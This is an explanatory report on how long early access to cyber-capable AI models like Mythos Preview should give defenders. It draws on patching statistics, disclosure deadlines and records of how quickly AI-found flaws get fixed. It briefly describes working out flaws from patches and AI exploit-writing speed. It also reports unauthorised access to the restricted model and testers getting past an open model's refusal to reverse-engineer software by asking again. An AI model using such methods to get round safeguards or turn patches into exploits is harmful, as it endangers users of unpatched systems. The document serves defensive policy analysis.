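# How long defenders need early access to cyber-capable AI models, and who should get it

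## What a defender-first window is and what it must outlast

An AI model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who maintain that software and people who want to break into it. Its developer can release the model to everyone at once, keep it from everyone, or give some defenders access first. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic chose to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to a group of large companies and more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did so because, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

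A defender-first window is the period in which selected defenders can use a model and the public cannot. It is needed because developers can't easily release a model that can patch flaws but not exploit them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not train the model to attack software. That ability came from general gains in coding and reasoning, which help the model both patch flaws and exploit them. The researchers expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes. Attackers got fuzzers too, but fuzzing is now a routine part of securing open-source code. The researchers worry that attackers could come out ahead in the short run if AI companies release models carelessly.

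On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison raised the cynical reading that "too dangerous to release" makes good advertising, then set it aside. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) pointed to maintainers of Linux and of the download tool curl, who were already receiving large numbers of AI-written flaw reports that turned out to be good.

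Staged access, meaning release to successive groups of users, predates the current programmes for cyber-capable models. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, between February and November 2019 because it feared the model would be used to produce fake news and spam. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that students at two universities replicated the model in the meantime. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) later named the arrangement most programmes now use, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and approved users work with it remotely.

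### The vocabulary of flaws

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

A zero-day is a vulnerability with no patch yet. Anthropic uses the word only for flaws the software's developers do not know about, but the broader sense is more useful for judging exposure, because users are no safer when a supplier knows about a flaw but has not fixed it. An n-day is a disclosed or patched vulnerability that is still present on many machines, where n is the number of days since the disclosure or patch.

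Coordinated disclosure means privately telling the software's maker about a flaw and publishing it after a fix or an agreed deadline, commonly 90 days. While they wait, the people who know may agree on an embargo, a promise to keep the flaw secret until a set date.

### One flaw, from discovery to installed patch

The following example, including its day counts, is invented. A small open-source library unpacks compressed files. Each file begins with the length of its contents, which the library uses without checking. An attacker who enters a false length can make the library write past the end of its memory and run the attacker's code. A company has built the library into its mail server, which a hospital runs.

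On day 0 the company's security team gets access to a restricted model. Nothing is safer yet, because the team still has to choose targets and set the model to work. It might do this as Carlini and colleagues did. They put a program in a container cut off from the internet, had the model rank the files by how likely each was to contain a flaw, and started separate copies of the model on the most likely ones. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000. On day 5 a run finds the unchecked number.

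Someone then has to check the finding. Carlini and colleagues asked a fresh copy of the model whether each report was real and interesting, then paid human specialists to confirm the most severe ones before telling any maintainer. The specialists gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Their checks took time, but Anthropic accepted the delay to avoid overwhelming maintainers with unsorted reports. In the invented case, checking ends on day 12, and the team reports the flaw to the library's volunteer maintainer on day 13.

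The volunteer writes a fix by day 30. Testing takes until day 40, because a strict check would reject some old but harmless files that carry wrong numbers, and because the company must make sure that its mail server still works. On day 45 both publish their patches and an advisory. The hospital, which cannot take its mail down whenever it likes, installs the patch on day 75.

For the first 44 days, the hospital was as exposed as if nobody had found the flaw, unless the company had offered a workaround such as switching the feature off. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure is a Process, Not an Event*, from CERT/CC, the disclosure coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, places the release of an update "in the middle of a process". In CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the organisations running the software handle all of the last phase, deployment, but have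 almost no part in the earlier ones.

From day 45 the hospital is worse off than before, because the patch shows where the flaw was. An attacker compares the old version with the new one and works out the mistake from what changed. In the invented library, the change is a line that compares the stated length with the real one, and any competent reader can tell from it which number to falsify.

Willison heard an Anthropic researcher mention a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and, out of curiosity, looked for the fix using only public pages. He found an entry in the project's list of fixes and followed it to the source code, where he saw the new check among lines that were 25 years old.

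Turning a located flaw into a working exploit used to take specialists days or weeks, which gave users time to update. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that Mythos Preview could build a working exploit from a patch to Firefox's JavaScript engine in just under an hour, 18 days before the browser release containing the fix.

For the invented flaw, a 45-day window would cover everything up to publication, but the window needs to last 75 days because the hospital doesn't install the patch until then. If the developer opens the model to the public on day 60, the hospital spends 15 days facing attackers who have both the published patch and the full model. Even if the model cut everything up to the finished fix from 30 days to one, the hospital would still not install the patch until day 46, because testing, publication and its own maintenance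 schedule would take as long as before.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal model on this asymmetry. An attacker must find a flaw, write an exploit and strike. The defender must find the same flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for installation. In the model, better AI does not speed up installation.

Some computers are patched even later than the hospital's, and some never are, so no window can last until every machine is patched. A realistic target has to be patching some share of machines, or the ones whose failure would do the most harm, before the window closes.

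Between day 45 and day 75, an attacker no longer needs a model that can discover the flaw, only one that can read the patch. Weaker models can sometimes do that. In the Firefox tests of Xiao and colleagues, Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.8, with its safeguards turned off, built two exploits, while Mythos Preview built eight. Restricting the stronger model therefore protects the hospital well until the patch is published, but only partly afterwards. A successful defender-first programme will also publish many patches, and each one will show anybody with a weaker model where to find a flaw.

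### What ends the head start

The developer may open the model to more people. Anthropic set no date for this in April 2026, but tied wider use of models in the class of Mythos Preview to better safeguards, meaning systems that detect and block dangerous outputs. In October it opened three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for. A wider release with working safeguards only partly ends the head start, because the public version is worse at attacking than the defenders' version. If the safeguards fail, attackers have the model from the day of release.

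Attackers may also obtain a substitute model that is good enough for the same job. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that in mid-2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. The strongest open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well as a Claude model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated intrusions. A gap of four to seven months implies that an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. That is a rough guess, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and rivals may need longer to match it.

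According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI regards this gap as the time defenders have to prepare. Monitoring and user limits work only when someone controls access to the model, so they do not work on a model that an attacker runs on their own computer. One open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused to reverse-engineer software, but the testers got past the refusal by asking again.

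The remaining danger is a leak, which can happen very early. A handful of people in a private online forum reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, according to a Bloomberg story republished by Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from another company. They reportedly did not use the model for attacks. The developer can end this kind of intrusion by closing the account, but it cannot reverse a theft of the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Solaiman notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days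 after its developer first offered it as a hosted service.

The findings can leak even if the model stays secure. A stray copy of an email or a careless remark at a conference is enough. CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* warns that merely knowing a component has a flaw can sometimes lead a determined person to it. Such a leak undermines defenders' head start only on the flaws it exposes.

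The head start ends when the first of these events happens, and the developer chooses the date of only one of them. If a company announces a six-month window, defenders therefore get a head start of at most six months.

### Embargoing a flaw and restricting a model

An embargo and a restricted model both keep something from attackers for a while, but an embargo covers a fact, such as "this library fails to check a number it uses". CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* treats an embargo as an informal agreement that any participant may leave. It recommends a length of a few days to a few months and as few people as possible, because more time and more people both make failure more likely. Others can also find the same flaw during an embargo. For that reason, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA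 wrote with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, cautions that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk.

Developers can control a restricted model more easily than shared information because, as Shevlane explains, they are lending out the use of a tool. They can watch what people do with it and withdraw it later. Nobody can take back information once they have shared it, and recipients pass it on easily. Restricting a model also covers flaws that nobody has found yet, which no embargo can do, but when the restriction fails, all of those flaws lose that protection at once.

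Landolt and colleagues describe the benefit of the embargo as an information advantage, and the benefit of a restricted model as a capability gap. (They use the word "embargo" differently, to mean withholding a model from everybody.) They say coordinated disclosure works as long as attackers don't already know the flaw, the maker patches it before others rediscover it, and installing the patch takes less time than turning it into an exploit. Cheap AI discovery and fast AI exploit-writing undermine all three conditions, so defenders have to rely more on the capability gap.

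In practice a programme relies on both. Once the model points out the unchecked number, the engineer who reads the output knows about the flaw, and closing the engineer's account does not change that. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it knew of thousands of such flaws, and more than 99% of them had no patch. So that it could later prove what it had found, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents that do not reveal their contents. If the window had closed then, thousands of flaws would still have been under embargo, and people using the newly available model could have found many of them again.

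This also means that a developer cannot borrow the rules for embargoes unchanged. An embargo on a single flaw should include the few people who can fix it, but when a model finds flaws in almost any software, the people who can fix them include nearly everyone who maintains software. Each extra recipient also makes it more likely that the model or its findings will leak. How long the developer should try to hold the window open and whom it should let in therefore partly depend on each other. A group too small to fix the important software will need more time, but a larger group may not be able to keep the secret that long.

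## Measurements of how long organisations take to install patches

The invented hospital took 30 days to install its patch. The most widely quoted figures on real organisations come from the telecoms company Verizon, which pools data each year from almost a hundred contributors. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. That period ends five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the figures show how organisations coped with the usual number of flaws.

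Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers how organisations patch flaws on the KEV list, CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. Organisations fully remediated 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to full resolution rose from 32 days to 43. The sample included more than 13,000 organisations, according to the news site CyberScoop, and the median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up from 11.

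If the 43-day median and the 26% completion rate describe the same flaws, the median must cover only those that organisations finished patching. A 43-day median across all the flaws would mean that organisations had fully patched at least half of them. Out of 100 KEV flaws, then, organisations fully patched about 13 within 43 days of detection and about 13 more after that, and left 74 at least partly unpatched.

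The number is easy to misread. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* wrongly reports it as a mean. It is also measured from when a scanner first reports the flaw inside the organisation, which can be well after the patch came out.

### Counting the patches that never arrive

Statisticians call an unfinished case censored. The observer knows how long it has lasted so far, but not when or whether it will end. Medical researchers developed survival analysis to deal with the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial closes.

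Suppose ten machines in one company have the same flaw, and a scanner monitors them for 90 days. Staff patch seven of them, on days 3, 5, 8, 9, 20, 40 and 70, and the other three are still unpatched on day 90. The median patch time is nine days if only the seven patched machines are counted, but staff took 20 days to patch half of all ten.

The next year they are busier and never get to the two machines they would have patched on days 40 and 70. The median time for the five finished patches is now eight days, and the mean has dropped from 22 days to nine. Both averages have improved because they no longer include the two slowest jobs, even though the number of machines still unpatched on day 90 has risen from three to five.

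Survival analysis follows all ten machines from the start and estimates the share still unpatched at each date. In the first year, that share is 80% after one week, 50% after four weeks and 30% after 90 days. The method can also use data from machines that disappear before they are patched. Suppose one of the three unpatched machines is a laptop that drops off the network on day 10. Staff have patched four machines by then, so 60% are unpatched. Five unpatched machines remain on the network, and staff patch one of them on day 20, which makes the estimate 60% × 4/5 = 48%. This assumes that the missing laptop is as likely to be patched as the machines still on the network. If machines go missing because nobody looks after them, the estimate is too low.

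Qualys, a company that sells vulnerability scanning and supplied data to Verizon, drew such a curve from about a billion records. Each record is one KEV flaw on one machine. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives the share still open at set times after CISA put the flaw on its list:

| Days after listing | Open, year to October 2024 | Open, year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
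| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The problem in the ten-machine example also occurs in the full data. The share of records still open was higher in the second year at every date in the table. Anyone who looked only at the averages for closed records would have concluded that patching was getting faster, because the median time from detection to closure was nine days in both years and the mean fell from 32.0 days to 23.6.

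Qualys's median of nine days is shorter than Verizon's median of 43 days mostly because Qualys counts each machine separately. Verizon's "fully remediated" most naturally means that an organisation has dealt with the flaw on every affected machine, so one forgotten server keeps the flaw open. This also explains how organisations could close 91% of the machine-level records but only 26% of the flaws. If each machine independently had a 91% chance of being patched, an organisation with 14 affected machines would patch all of them about 27% of the time. In practice, machines are not patched independently (a whole department's laptops tend to get patched together), so the calculation shows only that the two figures are compatible.

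The right figure for a defender-first window depends on the harm being considered. Verizon's count is more relevant when an attacker needs only one way in, because an organisation then stays exposed until it patches the last reachable machine. Qualys's is better for estimating how many machines a worm could infect.

### The long tail

The half-life of patching, which is the time it takes to close half of whatever is still open, gets longer as time passes. A developer therefore can't use a single half-life to work out how long to wait for any target. Calculated from Qualys's figures for the year to October 2025, the half-life was about 22 days over the first four weeks after listing, about 82 days between day 28 and day 91, 147 days over the following three months and 317 days in the second half of the year. Between day 280 and day 364, the open share fell from 9.7% to 9.0%. At that pace,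 closing half of the remainder would take more than two years.

So each extra month of waiting lets organisations close fewer records than the month before. Extending a window from three months after listing to six would have let them close another 7% of the machine-level records, and extending it to a full year would have added about 4%. In Qualys's sample, 7% is still about 38 million records, but about 47 million would have remained open at the end of the year.

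The time organisations take to reach a target such as "90% patched" can also change from year to year. In the year to October 2024, they reached it within six months of listing, but a year later they took about nine. A developer who had used the earlier data to set an early-access window would have closed it roughly three months too soon.

The machines patched last contribute more to total exposure than their number suggests, because they stay vulnerable for so long. Qualys measures this in exposure-days, the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the days each one stays unpatched. Its example is Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines, of which 79% were still unpatched a week after disclosure and 42% on day 23. About 15 machines were still unpatched after a year.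 The first 23 days after disclosure, when patching was most intense, account for about 6,200 exposure-days. The rest of the year accounts for about 14,600, or 70% of the exposure after disclosure.

### Differences between kinds of machine

The curve mixes laptops that update themselves overnight with routers that nobody dares restart. Qualys found that PCs and the software on them patch fastest, with medians consistently under 14 days, because companies have automatic tools for them. Medians for the systems a company runs on were often measured in months:

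| Flaw and what it affected | Median days to close | Mean days to close |
|---|---|---|
| SpoolFool, Windows printing | 13 | 62 |
| Spring4Shell, a framework for Java applications | 49 | 266 |
| Jenkins, a server for building software | 63 | 146 |
| F5 BIG-IP, a network traffic appliance | 82 | 188 |
| Veeam, backup servers | 116 | 196 |
| WebLogic, application servers | 125 | 242 |
| Cisco IOS XE, routers and switches | 232 | 263 |

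Qualys chose these flaws because it had complete records of when attackers first used them. It acknowledges that this may favour high-profile cases, but the differences are too wide to be explained by that alone. The worst case it mentions is ActiveMQ, software that passes messages between programs, with a median of 530 days.

In several rows the mean is far above the median. For Spring4Shell, half of the closures happened within seven weeks, but the slow ones raise the mean to almost nine months. In the Cisco row, the median and mean are close together, so slowness was typical and can't be explained by a few neglected devices.

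This matters for choosing a target share of patched machines, because most of the machines counted as patched can be PCs. Attackers can do more damage through a backup server or a router than through one laptop, and such servers and routers stay unpatched longest. If a developer waited until 80% of all machines had a patch, most of the important ones might still be unpatched.

These figures don't list hospital equipment or factory controllers separately. For devices of this kind that need a maintenance slot, Qualys's figures for delays on servers and network equipment are a better guide than its figures for PCs. The surveys cover only organisations, so they exclude privately owned phones and home routers.

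Flaws in unsupported products stay unpatched indefinitely because the supplier has stopped issuing patches. The security testing company Edgescan reports in its *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2026) that outdated or unsupported software made up 18.5% of the serious application flaws it found on internal systems. About one in seven of the catalogued flaws it found on internet-facing systems in 2025 had an identifier from 2013 to 2015. A longer early-access window can give owners time to replace or isolate machines running unsupported software, but only if they know they have them.

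### Edgescan's averages

Edgescan also publishes a mean time to remediate for each industry. The best-known figure, from its *2025 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2025), which uses 2024 data, is 63 days for the software sector. Software was the fastest of the 14 sectors, and construction was the slowest at 104 days. The 2026 edition gives a lower figure for software, 53 days in the text but 55 in the table, and a higher one for construction, 123 days.

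Edgescan's mean combines the time companies take to install suppliers' patches with the time they take to fix their own code, because Edgescan tests its customers' own websites and programs as well as the products they buy. The serious flaw it finds most often is SQL injection, where a program lets an intruder slip commands to its database through an input field. If a company wrote the faulty program itself, its developers have to write the patch. The mean also excludes flaws that nobody fixed, and large companies left open 37% of the flaws discovered in a 12-month period.

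Edgescan found the opposite trend to Verizon. Its mean time to fix serious flaws fell from 74 days to 55 for applications, and from 55 to 39 for devices and networks. A falling mean alone would be weak evidence of improvement, given what happened in Qualys's data, but Edgescan's share of open flaws also fell, from 45% to 37%, so its customers may really have improved. Verizon's much larger sample is still the better guide to how organisations in general handle KEV flaws, because Edgescan counts all kinds of flaws and its customers are hundreds of organisations that pay for continuous testing.

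EPSS is a public score that estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw. Edgescan found that in 2025 flaws with an EPSS score above 70% took 134 days to fix on average, and those below 10% took 210. Organisations seem to take longer to fix a flaw when they don't expect an attack, although the year before there was almost no difference (116 days against 109). A flaw that an AI model finds during a defender-first window normally has no record of attacks, so it is not on the KEV list, and the KEV figures from Verizon and Qualys may be too optimistic for it.

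### Why installation takes so long

Installing a patch on a server can break programs that depend on that server, so staff test the patch first. Many companies then require approval for the change and allow changes only during set maintenance hours, which may be few for a server that many services rely on. Qualys says these restrictions, along with downtime and manual updates, are why its figures for servers and network equipment are so much worse than those for PCs.

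Some machines go unpatched because nobody remembers them or feels responsible for them. Qualys lists forgotten servers, remote laptops and equipment that employees installed without telling the IT department. For machines still unpatched after a year, it also blames unclear ownership and old system designs. A longer early-access period alone will not make such machines safer, because someone has to find them first.

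Organisations are also slow with fixes that need no patch, so testing and downtime can't be the whole explanation. Verizon looked at cloud accounts that suppliers and other outside companies had left without proper multifactor authentication, the second check after a password. It took about a month to resolve half of these findings, and only 23% of the companies resolved all of theirs. It took almost eight months to resolve half of the findings about weak passwords and wrongly set permissions. With no update to test, much of the delay has to come from attention, staffing and responsibility.

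The other explanation is volume. Verizon's researchers write that there are often "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time". In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Saeed Abbasi of Qualys (2026) argues that defenders didn't slow down in 2025, and points to the number of records, which rose 78% in a year to 527 million. Organisations patched 30% more machines before the flaw reached the KEV list than the year before, but these early patches fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of the total.

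Verizon suggests that the data may show a limit on how fast organisations can patch. The security company runZero reports that organisations at their best fix 30% to 40% of KEV records in the first week after detection, and that Verizon compares this rate to the speed of light. Another security company, Zafran, quotes the finding that the first-week rate "barely moved" despite three years of investment and official pressure.

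The comparison is too strong. Organisations closed about 118 million records within a week of listing in the year to October 2024 and about 168 million in the following year, an increase of 42%, although the share closed in that time hardly changed. The number of machines is also a poor measure of work, since an administrator can send one patch to ten thousand PCs almost as easily as to a hundred. And the PC medians of under two weeks come from the same companies that need months to patch their routers. The limit seems to come from patching manually, and automation could change it. Qualys, which sells such automation, draws the same conclusion.

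Whatever the exact limit, the volume of patches is a problem for defender-first programmes, because organisations have to install every patch that a successful programme publishes. If organisations had trouble when the number of urgent flaws rose from 11 to 16, a programme that published several times as many patches could lengthen the installation times it was supposed to outlast. Bundling fixes into a supplier's regular update would help, because organisations could then test and install them together.

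### Ordering agencies to patch faster

CISA can set patching deadlines for US federal civilian agencies, but not for companies. Under its earlier directive on the KEV list, each flaw had its own deadline, mostly 14 to 21 days. On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced this with a system meant to speed up work on dangerous flaws and postpone the rest (CISA, 2026).

Agencies now have to answer four questions about each flaw: whether the affected machine faces the internet, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether a successful attack would give them full or only partial control. The answers combine in 16 ways, which is why the scanning company Tenable describes a "16-tier" matrix. Depending on the combination, an agency has three days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next system upgrade to patch the flaw (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). The three-day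 deadline applies to flaws on the KEV list that affect internet-facing machines, if attackers can automate the attack or gain full control.

The three-day deadline includes weekends. Satter (2026) reports in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that attackers' use of AI was part of the reason for the change, and that agencies may also comply by disabling the product or taking it off the internet. That option makes the deadline more realistic than it sounds, because an agency can often disconnect a product in three days, although none could test and install every urgent patch in that time. In the top tier, agencies must also check whether an intruder has already used the flaw.

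Few flaws fall into that tier. The email security company Paubox reports that CISA analysed one large agency and found that 1% of its flaws needed action within three days, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Prioritising this way makes sensible use of scarce staff, but it depends on knowing which flaws attackers are exploiting. A flaw becomes more urgent when it is added to the KEV list. If the public release of a cyber-capable model led attackers to exploit many previously unexploited flaws at once, much of an agency's postponed patching could become due within days.

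There is little evidence on compliance. Agencies have 180 days to meet the new deadlines, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. That period ends on 7 December 2026, so nobody can yet say how well the system works. CISA has already used very short deadlines. In late October it gave agencies until Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, according to a report published that Tuesday (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

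In April 2024 CISA listed a Cisco flaw that spies had used against network equipment, and gave federal agencies seven days to fix it. Tenable found that organisations in the government sector took 116 days on average, more than 16 times the deadline. This is only one flaw, and Tenable's government category may include bodies that the order did not bind. Still, it would be unwise to shorten a defender-first window on the assumption that agencies patch within three days because a directive requires it.

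### What scanners do not see

All of these measurements cover only machines that somebody scans. Qualys has more than 10,000 customers, including most of the 100 largest companies in the United States. A dentist's practice or small water utility that has never bought a scanner is not counted. Such organisations probably patch more slowly, although a very small one that leaves automatic updates on could be faster than a bank. The measurements also omit any machine missing from a scanning organisation's inventory.

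Qualys also removed records that customers had marked as ignored or disabled. Some of these would have been false alarms or duplicates. Others may be real flaws that a company decided not to fix, and dropping those makes the curve look better. Flaws that joined the KEV list late in the year were observed for less time, which Qualys says can also make the end of the curve look better.

Other gaps in the measurements overstate how exposed organisations are. A scanner that reads version numbers will report an old program as vulnerable even if a firewall blocks the attack, the faulty feature is off, or outsiders can't reach the machine's network. Qualys calls for more of these measures where patches take months. They matter for early access because a defender who learns of a flaw can often block the attack the same day, long before installing the patch, and none of the curves show that protection.

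The curves also don't start when the supplier publishes the patch, which is the starting point needed for a defender-first window. Qualys measures one from the date CISA lists the flaw, which may be days or years after the patch came out, and another from the date a scanner first finds the flaw on a machine. An organisation that takes nine days from detection may have gone months without scanning before that.

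## Records of how quickly AI-found flaws get fixed

Organisations can install a patch only after somebody has checked the finding, reported it and published a fix. The most detailed public record of these steps for AI-found flaws comes from Anthropic, which has scanned open-source software with Mythos Preview and its other models.

### The 90-day deadline

Researchers who report a flaw privately set a deadline because the maker could otherwise ignore the report indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, is the group best known for enforcing the usual 90-day deadline. Its strictness caused a quarrel with Microsoft in 2015, according to Tech Brew.

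In 2021 Project Zero added 30 days for users to install the patch, and other researchers copied this "90+30" arrangement. Under Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for example, if a maker publishes a patch within 90 days, the security firm waits 30 days after the patch before releasing the details. If the patch comes out on day 20, the details follow on day 50. If there is no patch by day 90, the firm releases the details without waiting the extra 30 days.

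Both Project Zero and Anthropic changed their deadlines in November 2026 because of AI. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero would drop the extra 30 days and publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for a month after the patch only creates "a false sense of secrecy". Project Zero also made the change because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

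Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports sent on 1 January 2027. The old limit was based on the assumptions that people fix flaws at human speed and that a second finder is unlikely. Anthropic says neither is true any more, and that it is seeing more cases of someone else independently finding a flaw it already knows about.

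Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic still waits after a patch before publishing full technical details, although it has cut the wait from 45 days to 30. In the Firefox experiment described earlier, Mythos Preview turned a patch into an exploit in under an hour, which supports Silvanovich's view for attackers who have a model that good. The wait may still slow down other attackers.

Software makers told Project Zero that a sudden cut in the deadline would expose users to unfixed flaws and lead staff to put flaws from the strictest reporter ahead of more dangerous ones. Some makers might also give up on a deadline they had no hope of meeting. Project Zero is therefore phasing in its change. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company can grant 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress, and it will negotiate over software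 that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure.

A 90-day deadline does not show how long fixes take, and researchers do not always enforce it. When Anthropic announced its shorter limits, it had still not published some serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier. It gave the maintainers another 30 days.

### Anthropic's open-source scans

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. If the rest are similar, the scans had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, but that estimate is too high if the firms started with the most convincing reports.

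Fixes were far behind, as they had been in April, when under 1% of findings had a patch. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed the first public counts of reports and patches on to a security mailing list in May, and Anthropic (2026) last updated its dashboard on 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
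| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%. The figure includes reports sent only the week before, so it understates how many flaws maintainers eventually fix. The 1,596 May reports are a fairer test because all were more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, 61% would still have had no patch. Some were false alarms or duplicates that needed none, but most reports had clearly not led to a fix within the 90-day deadline.

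Anthropic also said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. This average has the same defect as the averages for installing patches, since it can only include completed work. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and nobody yet knew how long the other 455 would take.

The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws by November and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step" and says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Of the 5,087 reports sent, 3,225 skipped the outside check, including some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked.

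### 217 fixes or 629

Anthropic also publishes a ledger with one entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 entries marked as fixed on 2 November, 15 more than in early September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the ledger had 7,349 entries, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Of the remaining 5,276 flaws, 217 were marked as fixed, 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, and 193 had not yet been reported.

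Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment, but its definitions explain some of the gap between 217 and 629. The dashboard's figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for the patch. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a ledger entry shows the project and the kind of flaw only when the disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two sources and treats the 217 as a subset of the 629.

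The delay can't be the whole explanation. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard already showed 421 patched flaws in early September. Anthropic's usual wait after a patch was 45 days at the time, so the ledger should have had at least 400 fixes by November. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches and may be behind. VulnCheck's tally also suggests that 217 is too low, because it credits Anthropic with 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws. The 629 is probably closer to the real number of fixes, although outsiders can't check most of it.

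Anthropic calls a flaw a "duplicate" when it matches another of its own findings, so the jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600, mostly shows that its models found the same flaws repeatedly. VulnCheck instead sees the jump as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. Garrity's September review gives better evidence of rediscovery, because it found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

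### Why some maintainers asked for slower reports

By May, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. They were already receiving a flood of poor AI-written reports from other people, and many maintain their software in their spare time.

Fixing a flaw takes a lot of work even when the report is good. The PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP programming language, describes the steps in a guide for maintainers. Maintainers first have to establish who could trigger the flaw, what an attacker would gain and which versions have it. They have to run any attack code that came with the report on an isolated machine, because it could steal their passwords. They then write a test that fails on the faulty code, write the fix, and look for the same mistake elsewhere. They work in a private copy of the project where GitHub's automatic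 tests do not run, so they must run those tests themselves. Older versions may need their own patches. Finally, maintainers have to list the affected versions exactly in the advisory, because PHP's package installer blocks every version on the list. In April 2026, GitHub mistakenly widened the range in one advisory, and developers who used unaffected versions could no longer install them.

Checking false alarms also takes time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview in the spring, and after hours of checking, only one held up, as a low-severity flaw. In November he reported on a later batch of 45. VulnCheck says that of the 34 curl had published, it had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity and not yet assessed nine.

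VulnCheck thinks the curl results cast doubt on the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed as real. But it links the curl batch to OSS Scanner, which sends reports that no person has reviewed to projects that sign up, so the results are weak evidence about reports the firms did check. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as built for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company launched it in October because it had enough people to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings. Maintainers of projects that join do the checking that Anthropic's contractors would otherwise do.

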